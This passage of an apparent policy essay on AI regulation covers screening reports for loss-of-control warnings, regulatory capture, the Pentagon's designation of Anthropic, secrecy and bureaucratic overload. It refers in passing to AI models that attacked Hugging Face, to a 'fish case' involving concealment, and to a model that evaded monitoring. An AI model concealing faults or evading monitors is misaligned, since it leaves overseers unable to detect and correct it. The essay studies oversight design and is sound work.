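The third step is the most likely to fail, because somebody has to notice that a case about fish is really about concealment. After Three Mile Island, officials realised that similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the information together or passed it on. The NRC then set up an office to study operating data from every plant.

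An AI regulator would have far more reports to search. If it received 10,000 a year and 1% contained a real warning about loss of control, a list that caught 80% of those and wrongly flagged 2% of the others would produce 278 referrals. Only 80 of the referrals would contain real warnings, and the list would miss another 20 real warnings. A specialised authority could manage about one referral per working day, but only if most of them took an hour or two to dismiss.

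This route also works only if a product has customers. Most of the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face had none, so the authority would still need its own evaluators inside developers.

### Capture by large companies

Any company that can influence how officials use a power to stop training stands to gain a lot from it. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that a company shapes regulation to suit itself. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). The investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good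 guys", though Fortune (2025) notes that his firm has invested in it.

Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) describes the argument that followed. Dario Amodei replied to criticism from the investor Gavin Baker by writing that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones, for instance by exempting companies with low revenue or low spending on training. Sacks then predicted that any AI agency would become like the offices that issue American driving licences, with models waiting for approval while China pressed ahead. Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though it regulates them closely.

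The restaurant comparison is not much help, because opening a restaurant doesn't take hundreds of millions of dollars. Amodei's exemptions are a better answer because they protect startups. But a challenger loses its exemption just as it becomes a serious competitor, when the established companies already have compliance departments and know the officials. Sacks is right to worry about that, though the cost of training would keep most rivals out even if no licence were required.

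Hashim makes nearly the opposite accusation. He thinks the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress was too weak, and that the company's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety. Both kinds of capture are possible, and a law that guards against one may encourage the other.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives would require private verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry and to disclose their funding. Verifiers would lose their licences if they stopped being independent. For the separate yearly audit, neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, although the developer could pay for the audit.

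The same text would let the regulator raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them, which gives lobbyists an opening. Companies could ask an official for an exemption, but anyone who thought the rules had become too loose would have to go to Congress. The coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to set the standards itself. That would keep companies from writing their own, but officials can also become too attached to an industry's success, as the atomic commissioners did without any suggestion that they were bribed.

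### Political misuse

Officials can also use a safety power to punish a company they dislike. The nearest American example is the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which can shut a company out of defence work. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) traces the dispute to Anthropic's request for assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions.

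The courts have disagreed about what followed. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that a federal court in California found a parallel designation, under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Every developer has that ability, so officials could use the same reasoning against almost any of them.

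The designation did not stop any training, but it shows what a vague security power allows. A development authority should be able to order a pause only on grounds the law lists, with written reasons and a prompt hearing. It should also not take orders from departments that buy AI. The Pentagon was a customer in this dispute and wanted a product without restrictions, which gave it a conflict of interest much like the atomic commission's.

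The July FRONTIER text offers little protection here, because the commerce secretary would appoint the official in charge. A board with fixed terms would be harder to control if courts stopped a president from firing its members early. A board can still make bad decisions, as the three-to-one vote in 1956 showed. But the dissenter, Thomas Murray, had told the chairman of the responsible congressional committee about the safety advisers' doubts, and Congress tightened the licensing rules the next year. An agency with a single head would have had no dissenting member to alert Congress.

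These safeguards would not protect foreigners. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Claude Fable 5, and Kahn cites a report that the UK government is studying the harm that losing access to American models would cause. Foreign customers have no obvious court in which to challenge such an order. The safeguards would not cover the government's own use of AI either. The July FRONTIER text excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk.

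### Secrecy and paperwork

An authority that holds companies' secrets can also hide its own mistakes. In 1971, while it was asking for money for new reactors, the Atomic Energy Commission tried to keep failed tests of an emergency cooling system from the public and from the congressional committee that oversaw the commission. Congress had already required the safety advisers' reports on licence applications to be public, but that rule did not cover the tests.

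The FRONTIER text would let companies redact what they publish, and the regulator could set standards for justifying the redactions. The coalition's letter also mentions protection for whistleblowers. In the fish case, the authority could publish its decision and a summary of its reasons immediately, and the test results after the developer had fixed the fault. Some details might have to stay secret for longer, because an exact description of how a model evaded monitoring could help someone repeat the evasion. Outsiders would then have to trust the authority's account of the evidence they most wanted to see.

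More rules can even reduce control. Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, suggests four ways this could happen in organisations that use AI:

1. Responsibility spreads over so many departments that nobody clearly has it.
2. Committees appear that can advise but not refuse.
3. Outside suppliers control the systems for which the organisation has to answer.
4. Overlapping procedures leave people unable to act.

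Frimpong has not tested this theory. The second and fourth problems seem quite likely in a joint regime, since each of the six steps in the fish case creates documents, and an official can feel busy handling them without stopping anything. The remedy is to name the person who can give each order and to rehearse the order, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend for AI companies. A rehearsal would show whether a pause takes effect within the hour, but not whether the panel would dare to order one if it put a large company's lead at risk.
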